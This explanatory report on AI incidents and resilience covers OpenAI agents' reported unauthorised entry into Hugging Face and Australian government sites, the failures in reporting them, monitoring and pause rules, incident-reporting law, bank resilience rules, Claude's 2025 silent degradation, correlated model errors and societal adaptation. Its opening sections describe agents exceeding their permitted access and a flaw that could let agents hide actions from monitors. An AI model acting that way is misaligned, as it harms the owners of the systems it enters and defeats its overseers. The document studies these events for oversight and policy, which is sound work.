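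OpenAI could have acted much earlier. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. When the activity caused an outage in July, the people who handled it did not know how significant the earlier observations were. They repaired the affected service, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In Hollnagel's terms, the company had done some monitoring, but what it saw did not reach the people who had to respond.

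OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system reads the reasoning that models write down as they work, but OpenAI had not been running it on these tests. The claim is plausible, but it probably makes the monitor look better than it is, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it knew about the incident, then tested it on the same records. It is unknown how well the monitor would catch a different kind of misconduct.

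### The 83 days before Australia knew

Services Australia did not notice the agent. OpenAI discovered the access in a review of past training and evaluation runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not detected that attack, OpenAI might have started its review much later, and the Australian government might have learned of the access later still.

The gap was 83 days in either time zone alone, or 84 if counted from 18 June, the date in San Francisco, to 10 September, the date in Canberra. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show what happened in that time.

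| Stage | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | At most 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to closure of the portal | 10 to 15 September | 5½ days |
| Closure to public announcement | 15 to 24 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. A weekend passed before they began to test whether the vulnerability was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

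The government rated the impact as low. The agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The portal held aggregate statistics on the use of medical services, so treatment did not depend on it. Officials could switch it off without a replacement and were already considering whether to retire it. A hospital's booking system would have been much harder to switch off, and five and a half days would have been far too long to wait.

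Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that the company had wanted to understand more before it contacted anyone. A false alarm wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent the time of the access and the name of the portal in August, and Services Australia could have checked its own logs while OpenAI investigated. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of identifying its agents, when the attack was already public, but took at least four weeks to tell Services Australia. The volume of records under review may explain part of the difference, but Services Australia needed the warning more because it did not know about the access.

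Australian officials also tried to influence when the public found out. On 18 September Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Secrecy is reasonable while a vulnerability is open, since publicity could attract attackers. But this portal had been offline for three days, so the case for secrecy was weaker, even with staff still checking logs and briefing ministers.

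TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. The attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe case the company had found, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, so the notifications don't mean 100 attacks of that kind. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expected the work to take months. The search was possible only because the company had kept its records. If it had deleted them after each test, people might never have learned about the Medicare access.

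### Inquiries in Australia

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and set up a task force. Three days later the chair of a Senate inquiry asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI apologised for its models' actions and for its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September.

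Kwon repeated the apology on 6 October to a separate parliamentary committee in Sydney. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state websites. Anthropic told the same committee that it knew of no incidents of its own involving Australian government sites.

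OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, even if it has only partial information, and to update them regularly. Its review of past tests goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Australian government is examining whether the breach broke Australian law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

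In August, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity, according to a survey cited in the Straits Times article. The researchers surveyed them before the announcement, so the figures cannot show whether the breach increased distrust of AI and are useful mainly as a baseline for later surveys.

### Pausing and restarting

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted the research model mainly responsible and took it out of use. It also stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then assessed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs could produce more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according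 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

The company also adopted a rule that its monitoring system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the staff on duty cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas in May and July testing went on because nobody had shown that the signs were serious. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

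This rule allows up to an hour to stop an agent. Stopping the agent within an hour would have made a great difference in the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about three days, but none in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Despite the rule, another research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, teams of AI agents searched the company's research environments for weaknesses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the search also helped organisations unconnected to OpenAI.

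OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had published results from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The review found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

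The pause was a real precaution because it interrupted expensive work and led to repairs. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them. Waymo, by contrast, has to satisfy California's Department of Motor Vehicles before its cars can return to the state's freeways. A similar outside check on OpenAI would take time and require inspectors with rare skills, but two outside groups, METR and Redwood, had already found weaknesses the company had missed.

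### What reporting law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

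- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception.

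A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended definitions largely follow California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. They report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

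The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but a voluntary code of practice does. OpenAI has signed the code in full, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. After learning that their model was involved, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

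The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed its main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, which in practice delays those reports too. The reporting duty for general-purpose models remains in force.

OpenAI added a voluntary reporting scheme on 16 September, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case of misalignment, which the company defines broadly as behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Staff then decide whether to publish the case and how much investigation it needs first.

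| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymous annual summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The office's annual report |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The individual reports stay confidential |
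| OpenAI's scheme | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | The public | The cases OpenAI chooses to publish |

The business-day targets come from Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen into the track for complex cases. OpenAI has therefore set itself no deadline for the most serious incidents. Some of these incidents take months to investigate, but a company can publish a short first notice and add details later, as financial regulators already require banks to do.

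### Applying the rules to the Medicare case

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare access. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth category fits poorly because the agent entered a government's system, and the documents tabled in parliament contain no sign that it deceived OpenAI. New York's law probably would not have required a report either, had it been in force.

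The EU code comes closer to requiring a report, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But officials rated this breach as low-impact, it happened outside the EU, and the model was unreleased. OpenAI could cite any of these facts to argue that the code doesn't apply.

If each rule had applied and OpenAI had discovered the access on 12 August, the latest possible date, its report would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU's rule for cybersecurity breaches, and 27 August in California. All three deadlines would have fallen at least two weeks before the email to Services Australia. However, the reports would have gone to authorities in New York, the EU and California. None of the rules required OpenAI to tell the organisation its agent had entered, which was the only one that could close the portal.

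All three deadlines also start only when the company knows about the incident, so they would not have shortened the first 54 days. A company that never searches its records would have nothing to report. OpenAI did search, and it faced a parliamentary inquiry and worldwide criticism as a result, which could discourage a less careful competitor from searching. Companies that have a duty to report therefore also need a duty to monitor their agents and keep records of what they do.

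If companies had to report every unexpected action, officials would also spend their time on harmless cases and might miss a dangerous one. The Next Web mentions that OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts, an incident that caused no measurable harm and doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. A reasonable compromise is for companies to tell the owner of an outside system within a few days whenever an agent has entered it without permission, and to report only cases above a certain level of severity to regulators. Companies can wait to publish the details until the owner has closed the vulnerability. Cruise's false report in 2023 shows that regulators also need access to the original records, because a company can report on time and still leave out the most important fact.

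### What incident databases can show

Because the individual legal reports are mostly confidential, the public depends largely on databases built from news coverage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the Medicare access as incident 1707 and links it to five reports. Such entries record that a kind of failure has already happened, which helps anyone doing a hazard analysis or judging whether a later failure was foreseeable.

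The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to classify news stories. It separates incidents, in which harm happened, from hazards, in which harm plausibly could happen. OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) is a hazard entry about a warning from Sam Altman, with no actual harm, so adding hazards to incidents counts some warnings as failures.

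Neither database can provide a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Press reports cover only some failures and usually don't give the number of opportunities. The number of reported failures also depends on how interested journalists are. If 200 failures happen in each of two years and the press covers 5% of them in the first year and 30% in the second, the count rises from 10 to 60 although the systems are no less safe. Failures can also happen without raising the count, since a database built from news could not have listed the Medicare access until somebody disclosed it, three months after it happened.

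OpenAI's review could provide better figures because it covers a known number of agent runs, in the billions. If the company found 1,000 unauthorised entries in two billion runs, for example, the rate would be one in two million. OpenAI would have to publish how it defined an entry, how many of the runs had internet access, and how many known cases its search method missed for such a figure to be useful.

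## Financial rules that assume a service will fail

Laws on AI incidents mostly set out what a company must report after something has gone wrong. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU also make banks and insurers prepare for disruption. In Britain, each firm must decide how much disruption it could tolerate and show that it can stay within that limit. The rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

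A bank's fraud screening shows how these rules work. Suppose a British bank handles a million payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. An AI model from an outside vendor scores every payment and holds 1,000 for staff to check, including 160 of the fraudulent ones.

### Planning for a failed fraud screen

Two regulators supervise the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is responsible for the treatment of customers and the conduct of markets. Under the PRA's operational-resilience rules, in force since 31 March 2022, the bank first lists its important business services, which are those whose disruption could endanger the bank or, for larger firms, the country's financial stability. Payments belong on the list. Fraud screening is an internal activity, so it isn't listed, but the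 bank still has to make it resilient as part of the payment service because no payment leaves the bank until the model has cleared it. The PRA gives the similar example of a trade that cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it.

The bank then sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption to the service that it could accept. This must include a length of time and can include other measures. For example, the bank might decide that payments can stop for no more than eight hours, or run below 80% of normal volume for no more than a day. The bank has to stay within these limits even on busy days such as payday.

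The bank sets this limit by assuming that a disruption has happened, regardless of how likely it was. The failure table for the triage assistant, by contrast, gave rare failures lower scores. Ignoring likelihood suits AI systems well, since few banks could say how often a new model will fail.

The bank next maps the people, processes, technology, premises and information that the service needs, including those of its suppliers. The map might show that the fraud vendor rents its servers from a cloud company and uses another company's language model to summarise suspicious cases. If any of these suppliers fails, the bank is still responsible for staying within its tolerance. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) writes that such maps are often incomplete, because AI may come inside a purchased product or a team may add it without telling the people who keep the register.

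Finally, the bank tests whether it can stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. For example, the vendor's model might go down at 9 a.m. on payday. The bank could stop all payments, let them all through unchecked, or fall back on older rules, such as holding any large payment to a new recipient. If the older rules hold 1% of payments, staff have 10,000 to check instead of the usual 1,000. At five minutes each, that takes more than 100 people working eight hours, compared with the usual 10 or 11. Waymo's remote assistants faced the same kind of surge in the San Francisco blackout. A rehearsal would reveal the shortage of reviewers within an hour or so, which a written plan that only lists "manual review" does not.

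Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. The PRA accepts that some events, such as the loss of power or telecommunications, may push firms outside their tolerances however well they plan. It still expects firms to test scenarios they think they would fail, and boards to explain why they consider such a failure acceptable.

### Reporting deadlines in Britain and the EU

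New British reporting rules take effect on 18 March 2027. Under the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026), a firm must report an incident if it reasonably believes the incident could cause consumers intolerable harm, threaten the soundness of the firm or others, or damage market stability or confidence. Firms do not have to report near misses.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risks, keep a register of technology suppliers, test their systems and report major incidents. Some of the most important firms must also let specialists attack their live systems in a controlled test at least every three years. DORA concentrates on information technology, while the British rules start from the service a firm provides and also cover staff and buildings.

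| Report | Britain, from 18 March 2027 | EU, under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within 24 hours of deciding that the incident meets a threshold; payment providers have 4 hours from detection | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Update | When there is significant news | Within 72 hours of the first report |
| Final | Within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 in exceptional cases | Within one month of the latest update |

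In Britain, only payment providers and a small group of other important firms have to send the later reports. The bank in the example provides payments, so it would have four hours to send its first report. By comparison, the FCA found that many firms were reporting incidents several days after detecting them.

These deadlines, like those in AI incident law, start only once someone has noticed the problem. A bank notices quickly when its fraud screening stops, because payments pile up. If the screening keeps running but catches less fraud, the bank may take weeks to notice.

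### The case that these rules miss wrong answers

Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that regulators have built two separate sets of rules. One set, which includes the EU's AI Act, covers whether an AI system is accurate, fair and well documented. The other covers whether a service keeps running. A bank can satisfy the first set and still depend on a single supplier it could not replace. Shelby argues that the second set was made for outages, so it tends to miss silent degradation, in which a system keeps answering but its answers get worse.

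Suppose criminals change their methods and the bank's model now stops 100 frauds a day instead of 160. If each fraud costs £500 on average, customers or the bank lose an extra £30,000 a day, or £900,000 in a month. Because the payment service stayed available throughout, a tolerance measured only in hours of interruption has not been breached.

The British rules address this better than Shelby's account suggests. The PRA already treats a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" as outside its tolerance, and expects firms to test for that as well as for outages. It recognises that continuing a service can be worse than stopping it, for instance when a firm cannot trust its data. The FCA's definition of an incident also covers damage to the integrity of customers' data.

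However, engineers normally use "integrity" to mean that nobody has altered or corrupted the data. In the fraud example, every record is intact and every payment arrives as instructed, but the model's decisions are wrong. The bank's lawyers could argue that no incident has occurred under the FCA's definition. The regulators could close this gap without a new law by stating that seriously wrong automated decisions count as a disruption.

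Shelby proposes that firms set a tolerance for correctness and decide in advance "how bad is too bad". The bank could run 500 past frauds through the live model every hour. If the model normally catches 400 of them, a fall to 250 would be obvious at the next run, and the bank could switch to its older rules. This test would reveal a botched update but not a failure to catch a new type of fraud, because the model would still catch the old ones. To detect those misses, the bank has to count the frauds that customers report later and compare them with the number the model stopped.

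Shelby relies on reasoning and invented examples and does not survey what banks already monitor. Fraud teams have a financial reason to watch their losses, so many may already do much of what Shelby proposes. Firms probably fall further short of the proposal where mistakes cost them little or take years to appear, as when a lender refuses people who would have repaid. Shelby also concedes that monitoring is harder when a firm rents a model from a supplier that may change it without notice.

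### Three faults in Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this silent degradation to three separate faults in the computer systems that run the models.

| Fault | Start | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September |
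| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software sometimes ignored the most probable next word | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. The problem grew much worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent more requests to those servers. The worst hour came two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong server. Some had many, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too.

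Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes of all the reported problems by 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began. The fix for the wrong-server fault did not reach every platform until 18 September.

Anthropic had tested its changes and released them to small groups first, but its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also produced different symptoms for different users, so the complaints looked random. Anthropic was testing the quality of answers, but its tools were not sensitive enough, whereas OpenAI had no test for the behaviour that went wrong in its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

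Each fault needed a different kind of monitoring. Counting which servers received which requests could have revealed the first fault on 5 August, before anyone judged the quality of an answer. An automatic check for Thai characters in replies to English questions could have caught the second within hours, and Anthropic has since added one. The compiler bug was harder to find because the same question could work once and fail the next time. Comparing answers to identical questions on different types of chip might have exposed it.

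General quality tests would have been slower. Suppose Anthropic had sent 1,000 test questions an hour through the live service, and the model normally got 5% wrong but got 25% wrong on the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the expected number of errors per hour would rise from 50 to about 52, a change too small to distinguish from the normal variation of about seven either way. With 16% affected, it would rise to 82, and the fault would be clear within the hour. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service, which would help most with large faults like the one on 31 August.

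The case supports Shelby's main point, since Claude kept answering throughout and users reported the problem. It also shows that the choice of supplier matters even when the model is the same. The wrong-server fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service. On Google's it affected less than 0.0004%, so a bank that rented Claude there would hardly have noticed.

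A similar problem followed in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to the coding agent that together made its work worse, although the underlying models had not changed. One change was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, after an hour's pause. A bug cleared it at every later step too, which made the agent seem forgetful, according to the company's explanation quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April and again promised stricter controls. The new faults were in the product built around the models, while its 2025 reforms concerned how it served them.

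### When the backup fails too

A bank worried about one supplier could hire a second. How much this helps depends on how often both fail together. Reliability engineers in the nuclear industry developed a simple way to estimate this, called the beta-factor model. If each system fails with probability *p*, and a share β of its failures comes from causes that hit both systems, the probability that both fail is:

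joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each fraud-screening service is down 1% of the time, so *p* = 0.01. If the two were independent, both would be down together 0.0001 of the time. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, that fraction rises to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108, which is nearly eleven times as high.

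| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that both are down | Hours a year without either |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.00503 | 44 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 88 |

Even if only 1% of failures have a shared cause, the time without any screening doubles. Halving *p* cuts joint failures roughly in half when β is 10%, whereas it would cut them to a quarter if the systems were independent. Removing a shared cause, such as a cloud provider that both vendors use, may therefore be worth more than buying a more reliable second system. Nobody has good estimates of β for AI suppliers, so the formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting hours of downtime.

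Different AI models can fail together by making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

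These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed, so they don't estimate β, which concerns how often the models fail together. In fraud screening, the only choices are to hold a payment or let it through, so two models that both misjudge a payment must give the same wrong answer. The bank therefore needs to know how often both misjudge the same payment. The percentages are more useful for tasks with many possible answers, such as naming the type of fraud, where the bank might hope that disagreement between models would expose a mistake. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because two good models can both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

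*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one. A bank would do better to buy the best model and check its answers against reliable records than to poll several weaker ones. Language models also have a related weakness as inspectors. Kim and colleagues found that they overrate the answers of less accurate models that share their mistakes.

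Similar models can also harm people who deal with several firms. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those rejected were presumably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the unfairness. Similarly, if one bank's model flags a customer's honest payments as suspicious, other banks could block them too, and changing banks would not help.

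### Dependence on the same suppliers

British financial firms increasingly get their AI from outside suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This figure doesn't show how many suppliers the firms depend on, and the dependence would be less worrying if it were spread across hundreds. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee gave a stronger warning, cited by Shelby, that concentration among the providers of models and computing could threaten the whole financial system. The FCA says more than 40% of the cyber incidents firms reported to it in 2025 involved a third party.

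Each bank knows only its own suppliers, so it can't see on its own how many others depend on the same model. Under the rules that start in March 2027, banks and many other firms must send regulators an annual register of the outside suppliers they depend on most. If 40 banks list the same model, the regulators will be able to see that.

Britain and the EU also supervise some suppliers directly. The British scheme came into force on 1 January 2025. The Treasury named the first "critical third parties" in July 2026: Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents (Bank of England, 2026, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3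 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU has designated 19 suppliers under DORA (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*). A supplier that withholds information from EU supervisors or refuses an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

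None of the nine British designations is for a company whose main business is developing AI models. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate critical AI and cloud providers, and said after the first round that specific AI firms might need to be designated too. There is a case for waiting, because a bank can replace a chatbot more easily than the cloud service that runs its accounts. But if a bank rents a model through a supervised cloud company, the model's developer still decides when to change it, and several of the faults described here came from changes that looked routine.

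Form3, which processes payments, runs its service on several cloud providers at once. This protects it if one provider fails, which removes one shared cause of failure from the beta-factor calculation. It would not protect Form3 from a bug in its own software if the same version runs on every provider.

### Whether staff can still do the work

Many firms name human staff as their fallback. Shelby argues that this protects a firm only if there are enough staff and they keep up their skills and practise. A bank that has scrapped its older fraud rules and retrained its reviewers has no fallback left, even if its register lists one. A firm can also lose its fallback gradually. If an AI assistant answers most customers' questions, managers have a reason to shrink the call centre a little each year until it could no longer cope without the assistant.

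The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, and the true drop plausibly lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

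The study cannot prove that AI caused the decline because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed over those six months could have contributed. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may miss more. Patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. Inattention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it would be no better for the patients examined without AI.

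Fraud analysts do different work, so the Polish percentages can't be assumed to apply to them, but the study does give banks a reason to measure their own staff. A bank could have analysts work one shift a month without seeing the model's scores. At 200 frauds per million payments, a random batch of 1,000 would contain only 0.2 frauds on average, so the bank should mix in past cases whose outcome it knows. Running the same cases through the model would show whether its performance had slipped too.

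## Proposals to make society more resilient to AI failures

Researchers have proposed ways for schools, small clinics and people who post photos online to prepare for AI failures, usually with government help. Banks rehearse the loss of their fraud screening because regulators require it, but these groups have no such supervisor, and most have no contract with the company whose AI system might harm them.

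### From a capability to its harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce the risk from AI. Capability-modifying interventions change what AI systems can do or who can use them, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Adaptation changes other parts of society so that the same systems, with the same availability, cause less harm. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and adaptation, such as building sea walls. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

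Bernardi and colleagues urge more adaptation because they expect restricting AI models at the source to become less effective. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, users can cheaply remove the safeguards from others, and thieves may steal models. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model without knowledge of virology can't help a medical student or a terrorist.

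The framework follows harm through five stages. One of the paper's examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes an email to deceive a particular person. Each measure in the table acts just before the event listed beside it.

| Stage | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing emails | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | A criminal gains access to it | Release it in stages and ban abusive customers |
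| Use | The criminal writes to staff at an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: hide staff names and contact details, and punish offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled and the criminal reaches secret files | Defence: train staff, and require a colleague's approval to open the files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones |

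Acting at several stages helps even if no single measure works especially well. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% reach secret files, and a fifth of those break-ins do serious damage. That makes ten serious cases a year. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve the figure at their own stage, about one case remains. This assumes that each measure is just as effective against attempts that get past the others. But criminals who persist after a company hides its staff list are probably more skilled, so defence may stop fewer than half of their emails.

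The chain also covers unintended failures. In another of the paper's examples, institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people no longer effectively oversee high-stakes decisions, and some turn out far worse than if a person had made them. Avoidance here means barring AI from certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, as regulators do with new drugs. Defence means audits and human checks, and remedy means removing the system from its role.

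Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples to help planners think of options, and do not claim that any of them works. A planner can use the chain to notice, for instance, that a country has spent money only on preventing attacks, not on recovering from them.

### The cycle of adaptation

A society adapts by repeating three steps. It identifies and assesses a risk, finds and compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this, which is close to what Woods calls sustained adaptability.

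The arms manufacturer might learn from a developer's published tests that models can now write convincing phishing emails, and from incident reports that criminals are using them to do so. It could then train half its staff to spot these emails, give the other half software that flags suspicious messages, and send everyone harmless imitations. It would adopt whichever approach resulted in fewer clicks, and repeat the trial when better models appeared.

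The cycle can fail because people don't understand the risk, because institutions lack money or skill, or because countries don't cooperate. Societies took decades to act on the evidence about smoking, and AI changes much faster than that. If a school system needs two years to redesign its exams and developers release a better model every six months, the new exams will be four models out of date when pupils first sit them. Measures that don't depend on the details of a model, such as supervised exams, avoid this problem.

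### Three accounts of resilience

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues sort measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to it. A hospital can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb it by isolating infected machines while backup systems keep essential services going, and recover by restoring data from offline copies. A government can adapt by giving organisations incentives to improve their security before the next attack. Absorption is a separate category in this scheme, whereas Bernardi and colleagues count a hospital's backup power as a remedy. The distinction matters to planners because keeping a service going during a failure takes different equipment and staff from repairing it afterwards.

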